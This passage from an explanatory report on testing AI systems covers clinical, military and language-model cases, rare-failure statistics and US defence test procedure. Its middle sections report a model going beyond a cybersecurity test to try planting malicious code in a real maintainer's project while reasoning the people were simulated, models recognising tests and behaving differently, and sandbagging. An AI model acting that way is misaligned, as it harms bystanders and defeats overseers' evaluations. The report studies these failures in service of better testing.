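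Wong and colleagues suggest that the model predicts sepsis better when patients arrive with it than when it develops in hospital, so it would perform better in places with many early cases. They recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. A hospital can do this with a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients but staff do not see the results.

The study measured the new model while staff were already seeing its alerts, which makes the measurements less reliable. It identifies sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably after the switch, so the effect was probably small. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original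 version of the model.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists when Google tried its eye-screening system there. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. Google's system identified signs of diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle return a result within 10 minutes.

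For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months, observing and interviewing nurses to learn what happened when they used the system. The system rejected photographs below a set quality to avoid unreliable results. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also sent every photograph over the internet for analysis, and at one clinic with a slow connection, staff screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

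The rejection rule was a sensible safety measure, and it worked as its designers intended. But accuracy measured on gradable photographs leaves out the patients who get no answer, and a laboratory with good photographs would have had few such patients.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected photographs together with the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient. This saved some patients an unnecessary journey without any change to the model.

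The model was accurate on Thai patients. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine sites in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. For disease that threatened sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, while the specialists who checked its work had a sensitivity of 84.8% and about the same specificity. In India, where the system has screened more than 600,000 people, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients and found 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe disease. Google employees took part in all of these studies, and Google helped pay for the Thai accuracy study, but the results in the two countries agree well.

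Together, the accuracy studies and the interviews showed that the Thai system's problems lay in the photographs, the internet connections and the referral rule, all of which were easier to fix than the model. The system would have looked like a simple success if judged only on the accuracy studies, and might have looked like a failure if judged only on the interviews.

### The Air Force's target recogniser

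In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported on an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program had performed well when the sensor viewed the scene at a slant and the task was to find one surface-to-surface missile. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above, and the task was to find several missiles, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", he said.

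The program estimated a 90% chance that its answers were correct, when only about 25% of them were. People often mistake the 90% for its measured accuracy before the change of sensor and angle. The 25% is a rough figure from a general's talk, so the case is good evidence that such a change can ruin performance, but poor evidence of how much performance usually falls.

Simpson worried more about the program's mistaken confidence than about its low accuracy. An operator who sees "90%" on the screen has little reason to check the result, whereas low confidence scores for unfamiliar images would at least have warned the operator. Testers should therefore compare confidence with accuracy under each new condition, because a confidence score that was reliable in the original test may not stay reliable.

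Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. But better data is hard to get, because an air force can't easily photograph an enemy's missiles from all sides the way a driverless car company can photograph pedestrians. Developers increasingly use artificial images made from real ones. These can add missing angles, but someone still has to check them against real images from those angles, which the developers lack.

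### Between the test points

Ordinary equipment also performs differently from place to place, but engineers can usually predict how. An aircraft has a performance envelope, a range of altitudes, speeds and weather within which it works properly. Inside that range, small changes in conditions mostly produce small changes in performance, so testers can measure a few points and estimate the rest. Some changes are abrupt, such as those near the speed of sound, but physicists know where to expect them.

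The Department of Defense guidebook warns that testers can't rely on this for many machine-learning systems. A small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and no theory predicts where this will happen. Failures may be scattered throughout the tested range rather than lying at its edges.

In an invented example, a target recogniser is right 92% of the time when it views targets from 30 degrees above the horizon, and 88% of the time from 60 degrees. If a radio or an engine produced similar results at two settings, an engineer might reasonably estimate 90% for the setting halfway between them. But the recogniser could be right only 50% of the time at 45 degrees, perhaps because a shadow at that angle makes a launcher look like a lorry.

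Testing every angle would not solve the problem, because angle is only one of many conditions. Five conditions with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs enough trials to measure accuracy. Design of experiments, the standard statistical approach, tests a well-chosen selection of combinations and interpolates between them. According to the guidebook, this approach tends to make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour.

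It recommends keeping the usual designs for average performance and adding a separate search for the worst cases, in which testers use each result to choose the next test and move towards conditions where the system starts to fail. Mathematical methods can sometimes also put a limit on how large a model's errors can be. A search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain, and a failure it finds may be so rare in practice that it hardly matters. To judge how much a failure matters, testers need to know the average performance as well as the worst case, and roughly how often each condition occurs in the field. Past data is a poor guide to that frequency when there is an adversary, because the adversary can make a rare condition common.

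### Stating what a result covers

A test result may not hold in another place, so testers should say which users, places and conditions it covers. Makers of driverless cars already do this with an operational design domain, which lists the roads, weather and traffic in which a car is designed to drive itself. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends model cards, in which developers record a model's intended uses and known weaknesses, and data cards, which describe where the training data came from. Testers can use both to choose what to examine.

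In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller statement, called an evaluation contract, which sets out what evaluators must specify before they use data from deployed systems to claim that one system is better than another. The table applies the contract's main elements to the 2026 study of Epic's sepsis model.

| Element | The 2026 sepsis study |
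|---|---|
| Ability in question | Warning of sepsis before it begins |
| Outcome measured | Sepsis according to a standard clinical definition, applied to hospital records |
| Opportunities to succeed or fail | 227,091 visits, with a new score every 15 minutes |
| Place and population | Adults at four US health systems that had each tuned the model locally |
| Origin of the data | Routine records, while staff could see the alerts |
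| Comparison | The original model on the same patients |

The result does not apply to a hospital that has not tuned the model. The study also states that the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, a condition that a busy emergency department could easily overlook. At Michigan, this requirement excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis. A hospital with a slow laboratory might have no usable warning for many of its sickest arrivals, even if the model's AUC is high.

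A system in wider use has more chances to fail. US regulators collect reports of crashes involving automated cars, but the reports do not include the miles driven, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road. Lin and colleagues contrast these reports with a study that compared crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars, over 7.14 million miles, with those for human drivers. That comparison applies only to the kinds of roads and conditions it matched.

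The evaluation contract is a proposal, and there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions, but writing one takes little effort. For machine-learning systems, it should list the conditions that testers tried. "Tested at 30 and 60 degrees" is safer than "valid from 30 to 60 degrees", because the second statement assumes that the system behaves smoothly between those points, which it may not.

### Scenarios from real work

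Developers can also make laboratory tests more like real use by basing them on the work people actually do. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, tried this with the US financial industry. They asked specialists to fill in a worksheet on how their organisations use AI, covering the task, the sector, the users, the intended outcome, the likely good and bad effects, and the measures of success. The uses described included drafting credit memos, supporting call-centre staff and filing reports of suspicious transactions.

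A language model then expanded these uses into 107 scenarios in three stages. It first produced titles and descriptions, then users, risks and measures, and finally a full narrative with a goal for the evaluation. People reviewed each stage's output before the model continued.

The 107 scenarios from Choong and colleagues are a clear improvement on the toy problems many developers start with, and other industries could build their own the same way. Choong and colleagues suspect that unrealistic scenarios explain part of the gap between laboratory and field results. That is plausible, but they have not yet shown that scores on their scenarios predict performance in a bank.

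The scenarios also come from specialists' descriptions of work, not from recordings of it. Specialists know a task's purpose and official steps but may leave out details too ordinary to mention. An eye specialist in Bangkok who filled in the worksheet might well have named nurses as the users and faster referrals as the aim, without thinking of the light in the examination room. A language model expanding the description will tend to add plausible details, and reviewers will tend to approve them, so the scenarios may cover typical cases well but include few unusual ones. Logs of real use would supply some unusual cases, but banks and hospitals often can't share their logs, and logs from an existing system don't show what people would do with a new one.

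Testers who imitate field conditions in a laboratory can only reproduce the ones they already know about. After seeing the Thai clinics, Google's researchers could have tested every later version at little cost in a darkened laboratory with a slow internet connection. Before then, they would have had much less reason to recreate those conditions. Laboratory imitation is therefore better for checking that a known problem is gone than for finding a new one.

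The National Academies report describes how some makers of self-driving cars have the cars save data when the human driver and the AI disagree, which tends to happen in situations the developers did not foresee. Engineers recreate those situations in simulation, vary them, and use them to retrain and test the next version. This cycle depends on a steady flow of data from the field. Military units near the front often lack the connection to send it, especially in a crisis, when conditions are likely to be changing fastest.

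## Failures that appear only at scale or outside a recognised test

A test could match the users and the place of use exactly and still miss failures. Some are too rare to turn up in a few thousand cases. Others appear only in conversations or tasks longer than the test allows, or only when the model does not recognise the test.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large p would have to be for their clean run to have only a 5% chance of happening:

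(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
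| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests, and would then happen about 100 times a day in a system used a million times a day.

The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use and testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Conversations in a user trial may not be independent, because each person can hold many of them. If 100 users hold 30 conversations each and failures depend entirely on how a person writes, the 3,000 conversations count as only 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

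When estimating how often a failure occurs, testers also need to count only the cases in which it could have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The search found four incidents, but most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so dividing by the full total would make the rate look too low. An earlier search had already found three of the four in only about 141,000 transcripts, all from cases where Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet.

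### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Developers can't run three million careful tests for every kind of failure, so researchers have tried to forecast rare failures from small samples. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request for forbidden instructions might get 9,999 refusals and one useful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the proportion of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test samples one answer and would almost certainly record a pass for this query, whereas the elicitation probability shows how likely the query is to cause a failure.

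They then rank the test queries by elicitation probability and look at how quickly it rises towards the top of the ranking. In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000), and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻² (1 in 100). The exponent halves when the queries are ten times as rare. If that pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻¹ (1 in 10), and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻⁰·⁵ (about 1 in 3). A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures, but 100,000 queries from the same source would probably produce several.

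In general, if Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches, the method assumes that

log(−log Q(n)) = A − k × log n,

which is a straight line when plotted against log n. The researchers estimate A and k from the ten most dangerous test queries and extend the line. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

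This assumption is reasonable if the worst queries in use are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test, but it would fail if they were of a different kind. For example, if a model's safeguards broke down in a language that none of the test queries used, developers could not learn this from the ten most dangerous test queries.

The forecasts did fairly well. The main experiments used queries that a language model wrote to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With 900 queries as the test and 90,000 as the deployment, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings for forecasting the single most dangerous query, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate, though mostly about tiny probabilities. Underestimating the risk is usually the worse mistake when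 deciding on release. The method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries, not just the most dangerous ones.

Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 full answers to each query. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

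The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, but Jones and colleagues note that real models handle billions a day. They expect the trend to continue at that scale but have not tested it. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, which removes the kind of distribution shift that caused so much trouble for the sepsis model and the target recogniser. In real use, people trying to misuse a model will also change their queries when the first ones fail.

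Later work has the same limitation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using 30% of a collection of 7,725 harmful queries to reliably forecast the worst of the unseen 70%. But the collection consists of 309 requests, each worded 25 ways, and the researchers split it at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were probably rewordings of requests in the 30%. These forecasts help show whether a known problem will grow with use, but provide much less protection against a problem that nobody thought to test for.

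### Long conversations and long tasks

A typical benchmark question starts a new conversation, which ends after one answer. A benchmark made of such questions can't reveal failures that occur only after 50 messages, however many questions it has.

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. It completes 90% of tasks with 10 steps but only 37% of tasks with 100 steps. If it notices and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, it completes 90% of the 100-step tasks. Success in long tasks therefore depends heavily on the ability to recover from mistakes, which one-step tests don't measure. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems in February 2026.

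The calculation treats the risk at each step as constant, but an early mistake can make later ones more likely because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Agents on long tasks also periodically replace the record of their work with a summary, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If the summary presents a guess as a fact, the agent may no longer have the material needed to check it.

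### The UK replay study

A failure of this kind occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on cybersecurity tasks inside a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In its written reasoning, the model treated the people involved as characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm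 resulted.

One explanation is that the model did not realise the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run. They took the summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. The model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the rules of the test allowed it.

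With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But the additions did not lower the attack rate, and even with all 16, the model attacked in every observed run. The model would have passed a safety test made up of direct questions in the same situation in which it attacked.

An explicit instruction reduced attacks much more than information did. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers put the instruction in the summary, but developers would normally put such a rule in the system's standing instructions or the user's request, where a model might follow it more reliably.

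Six of the seven models in this part of the study, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", interpreting the evidence in a way that favoured the conclusion that would let it finish the task. For instance, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such tools. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain the pattern well.

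Whether length caused the failure is less certain. The researchers suggest that training in acceptable behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. But a model in the middle of a task has a goal to reach as well as a longer record, so the difference may not be due to length alone. More direct evidence for an effect of length is that the further Mythos 5 had got into the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had found supported this. The study covers only cybersecurity tasks and relies heavily on the models' own written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour.

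Developer testing had not caught the problem. After investigating a similar incident with the same model, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had found no sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately faulty task with no permitted solution.

### Measuring test recognition

The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the replay because it too often recognised that the setting was a simulation. Test recognition is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, and it makes results harder to interpret if the model then behaves differently.

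The most direct way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it a transcript and ask. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model they chose up to five questions from a list of 20, some direct and some indirect, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. Each transcript's score was the share of questions to which the model replied "test".

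They use AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model, to show how well the scores separate the two kinds of transcript. The 12 models had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each company's family of models, the newest had the highest AUC.

Small choices in the method affect these numbers. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the difference between many of the models. How test-like the transcripts of real use looked also depended on which model had produced them. These transcripts came from public sources, so they may not resemble any one company's traffic.

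Asking the question also prompts a model to consider something it might never have thought about while working. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would recognise unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. Researchers get a lower limit by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its tests, but says that models are probably sometimes aware of being tested without writing it down.

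The two limits can be far apart, and the lower one varies widely. According to Li and colleagues, who cite the system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during that model's training. They also cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview on the possibility that models recognise a test without mentioning it.

### From recognition to different behaviour

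A model can recognise every test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to vary it while keeping the task the same. They can add or remove remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, or strengthen or weaken the patterns inside the network associated with recognising a test.

The results are mixed. When Anthropic weakened these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. Li and colleagues cite a similar experiment, reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that also changed safety-related behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the size and direction of the effect differed between models, and another in which adding or removing the remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight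 models (models anyone can download). Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but testers can't assume the size or direction of the change for a model they haven't examined.

An invented example shows how a large effect would distort a safety score. A model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 10% of all other cases, including real use. If it recognises 20% of tests, it misbehaves in 8.2% of all tests. If a later version recognises 98% of tests, that figure falls nearly sevenfold to 1.2%, although the model still misbehaves in 10% of real use.

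Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out a similar failure in Anthropic's newer models. They ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason in the model's reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
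| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. The newer models may have improved, become better at noticing what the researchers were looking for, or both. Anthropic attributes a decline in biased reasoning across its models to changes in training, and has some evidence for this.

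The two zeros in the table also have different causes. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because the attack was not allowed, which is more reassuring. But if each scenario counts as one trial, then by the rule of three, its failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 3%.

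Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra called the responses it was getting fabricated in 89% of runs, and a model that treats everything as fake may act more recklessly than it would on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence when a model has called its surroundings simulated. This seems right, because Mythos 5 had also called real people simulated.

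### The evaluation gap and real users

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable safety testing before release had become harder over the previous year. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. A model might, for instance, deliberately do badly on a capability test. Evidence about how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI is also limited, and Bengio and colleagues say more data from actual use is needed. The difference between pre-release test results and what happens after release is often called the evaluation gap.

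Tests with real users would close some of this gap. When people bring their own work, there is no invented scenario for the model to recognise, so it behaves much more as it ordinarily does. A trial in which participants act out a script, as in the Oxford study of medical advice, loses part of this advantage. AI companies can get some of the same benefit without a trial by building tests from real conversations.

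A trial can also reveal failures that build up over time, but only if it lasts long enough. A one-hour session with a coding agent will not show what happens after the agent has summarised its own work ten times. Participants need to finish whole tasks, and testers need to keep the full record, because a mistake on the first day may not cause a visible problem until the fifth day.

Most trials are too small to reveal rare failures. If 1,000 people each use a system 20 times, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has only an 18% chance of appearing. A staged release, which gives the system to successively larger groups with a check before each step, covers many more uses. If 10,000 people use the system ten times a day for a week, the same failure would occur about seven times on average. But if users notice and report only one failure in 100, the developer has about a 7% chance of receiving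 even one report. For rare failures, automatic monitoring of usage records may therefore help more than adding another thousand users.

Trials are also poor at finding deliberate misuse, because few volunteers will try to obtain instructions for a weapon, and people who seriously want them are unlikely to enrol. Developers still need experts to test for this kind of misuse by attacking the system.

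The best use of a modest trial may be to supply realistic queries for forecasting. Developers could draw hundreds of answers to each query, more than any group of users could, and use the method of Jones and colleagues to estimate how often the worst answers will occur in wider use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or small trials. The forecast would cover only the kinds of query that the trial's users typed, so developers would have to update it as new groups of people started using the system.

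## How defence organisations combine the two kinds of testing

The US military tries to make up for the limits of each kind of testing by planning the two together. The procedure is set out in two documents that took effect in December 2024, one for military equipment in general and one for AI.

### The cost of keeping them apart

The argument for planning the two kinds of testing together rests partly on how often equipment has failed its operational test. In the briefing *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, Pentagon test official DiPetto (2008) said that about half of the programmes completing their initial operational test were not rated both effective and suitable. He took this as a sign that developer testing was deficient, since it should have found the problems earlier. Suitability was the main difficulty. Of eight systems that DOT&E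 reported on in one year during this period, seven were effective but only four were suitable, mostly because of poor reliability.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, investigated the failures and found in its 2008 report, *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, that programmes had largely given up reliability growth over the previous 15 years. In reliability growth, engineers run a design until something fails, fix the cause, and check whether the next failure takes longer to occur. A programme could neglect this even if one organisation ran all its tests, so the 50% figure does not measure the harm done by separating the two kinds of testing. Separation may still have contributed, since DOT&E's list of causes includes developers' failure to understand how users would operate and maintain the equipment.

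The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) describes delay as another problem when contractor, developer and operational tests follow one another. Each group has to hand its results to the next, and years can pass between the setting of requirements and the final operational test. Adversaries improve their equipment during those years, so a system may meet all of its requirements and still do badly against the current threat.

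None of this evidence concerns AI. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the National Academies committee concluded that the two-phase process fails for AI, partly because it saw no clear line between developer and operational testing for software that keeps changing. It also described the Air Force's AI testing as largely ad hoc. But the Air Force had not yet bought modern AI through a major acquisition programme, so the committee had no series of AI programmes that had gone through both phases and failed. Its conclusion rests mainly on how machine learning works and on commercial practice.

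A year later, the Defense Science Board concluded more narrowly that current processes were generally adequate for software that recognises major combat equipment, because the equipment and sensors seldom change. Systems for defeating roadside bombs may need a new version within hours or days, so they need automated tests, with a person reviewing the overall results. Electronic warfare systems that adapt during a battle leave no time for human review, so testers have to check in advance the limits on what such a system may accept and do.

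The Board's view seems more accurate because it ties the amount of retesting to how fast things change, but it depends on somebody noticing the changes. The Air Force's experimental target recogniser was the kind of system the Board thought easy to test, yet it failed badly when the sensor and viewing angle changed.

### The test team and its plan

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the system, sets up a joint test team when the programme begins. The team includes developer testers, operational testers, users, intelligence staff, safety officers, and specialists in fields such as statistics and AI. It helps write testable requirements and a contract that gives the government the contractor's data.

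In a hypothetical project, software marks missile launchers in drone video, and analysts check each mark and report the launchers they confirm. A developer might propose requiring the software to find 90% of launchers in recorded video. An analyst on the team could point out that a report is useless after 10 minutes because the launcher will have moved, and a tester could turn this into a measurable time limit.

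The team can only do this if it is formed before the important decisions are made. GAO reviewed eight weapon programmes, and officials from nearly half of them said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy, the plan for how to develop and buy the system. Some programmes formed the test team only after writing that strategy. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said programme managers had little incentive to contact them early, since many preferred to delay testing while they dealt with other problems.

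The team next judges how much independent testing the system needs. Under the instruction, this is the risk-based level of testing, and it depends on the decision ahead and the data already available. A separate mission-based risk assessment identifies the parts of the system that a mission depends on and the threats that could disable those parts. For the recogniser, the team might decide that desert video needs little further testing but forest video needs a lot, because the developers have few examples of it and a missed launcher could lead to deaths.

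This saves effort where the existing data are good, but it can also mislead. Ten thousand video clips look like strong evidence even if they all came from one camera in one summer, and a team that treats them as strong evidence will plan too little new testing. The team also can't assess a risk that none of its members has thought of. This is a serious limitation for machine-learning systems, which can fail even in the middle of the range of conditions they were tested in.

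The team then links each decision to the data it requires, in a document called the integrated decision support key. A short version for the recogniser might look like this:

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | Where the data would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development | How many launchers the software finds, and how many false marks it makes, by terrain and weather | Developer tests on recorded video |
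| Let one unit try it | Whether trained analysts report more launchers with it than without it | Simulated missions shared by both groups of testers |
| Field it to every unit | Whether units report launchers in time when an enemy is hiding them and jamming communications | The dedicated operational test, plus any shared missions that qualify |
| Keep it in service | Whether performance has held up with new cameras, places and enemy tactics | Monitoring and follow-on tests |

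The table helps the team avoid collecting data that nobody will use, or having to make a decision without the necessary test. Its value depends on the measures in the middle column. *Safe and Effective*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that technical measures may not track operational performance, and recommends that programme offices keep revising the measures with testers and operators. If the recogniser's table were never revised, the team could end up with good data about a kind of launcher the enemy no longer used.

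### Shared events and the data that count

Operational testers attend developer tests and look for data they can use. The instruction requires that, before collecting this data, they draft the design of the final operational test, identify which developer tests could help answer some of its questions, and set criteria for which data will count.

Developers and operational testers can have conflicting aims during an event. When the recogniser crashes in the middle of a simulated mission, a developer will want to stop, find the fault and start again, while an operational tester will want to see whether the analysts can carry on without it. Because the developer's aim comes first in a shared event, the operational tester will sometimes be unable to collect the data.

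The Defense Science Board's 2024 report gives two common practical reasons why integrated testing falls short. Government test teams are not ready or not sufficiently involved, and the schedules of test ranges, facilities and users change unexpectedly. Schedule changes affect integrated tests more than ordinary ones because developers can often run a test without users, while an integrated test needs everyone on the same day.

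After the event, testers score the data, meaning they decide whether each result qualifies as operational evidence. Suppose the recogniser has been through 60 simulated missions. The contractor's engineers operated it in 20 of them, and another 10 used an older version of the model. In the remaining 30, trained military analysts used the current version, so those results may count. The results from the other missions are still useful to the developers.

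Setting the criteria in advance keeps a team from choosing which missions count after it has seen the results. Suppose the analysts succeeded in 21 of the 30 qualifying missions, a success rate of 70%, and the requirement was 80%. Without criteria set in advance, a team under pressure could decide that five of the nine failures involved unrepresentative weather. Leaving those out gives 21 successes in 25 missions, or 84%, and the system passes. The weather may have been unusual, but the team would also have to exclude successful missions in the same weather, which it is less likely to look for.

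Accepted data can also be rejected later, because the instruction requires testers to review any that a change in hardware or software may have affected. Fitting an aircraft with a new radio probably doesn't invalidate last year's measurements of its flight range. But retraining a recogniser can change its answers on any input, so a strict reviewer might reject the data from all earlier missions, while a lenient one might keep them all. Statisticians can instead give older data partial weight. The instruction encourages such methods, but they depend on assumptions about how similar the versions are.

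### The dedicated operational test

A dedicated operational test covers the questions that the shared events leave unanswered. It has to include all the other systems that operators would need on a mission. Earlier trials of prototypes, which the instruction calls operational assessments, can inform interim decisions but can't replace this test for major weapons. The operational test agency and DOT&E then analyse the data separately.

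If testers lose required data or fail to collect it, the test remains incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. This rule matters because in realistic tests radios fail and analysts forget to log the time of a report, often when the system is under most strain. Analysing only the complete records would therefore tend to overstate the system's performance.

Shared events make the final test smaller, which saves money and range time, but that test still comes late. If the recogniser's alerts distract analysts during a jamming attack, testers may not find out until the contractor has built the consoles. The instruction therefore calls for operational realism early in the programme, while redesign is still affordable. A realistic early test with an unfinished interface can be more useful than another thousand recorded video clips, even if none of its data qualify for the final evaluation.

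Software programmes follow a looser version of the procedure. They must deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Operational testers join the development process and watch the automated tests to decide which results they can trust. For each release, they choose between an operational assessment and a full operational test based on how critical the software is to the mission.

### Four sets of data for an AI system

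The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds rules for AI. It divides a model's data into four sets with different purposes:

| Data set | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Developers train the model on it | Developers and testers |
| Validation set | Developers use it to check learning and adjust settings | Developers and testers |
| Test set | Both groups measure the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
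| Independent test set | Operational testers judge performance on cases new to the model | Testers only |

The validation set comes from the same population as the training set, and the shared test set may too. A high score on either can therefore mean only that the model has learned patterns specific to one collection of data. The independent test set has to represent operational conditions. It should contain some cases like the training data, others unlike them, and possibly faulty inputs, such as video with missing frames. According to the manual, it should also grow over time.

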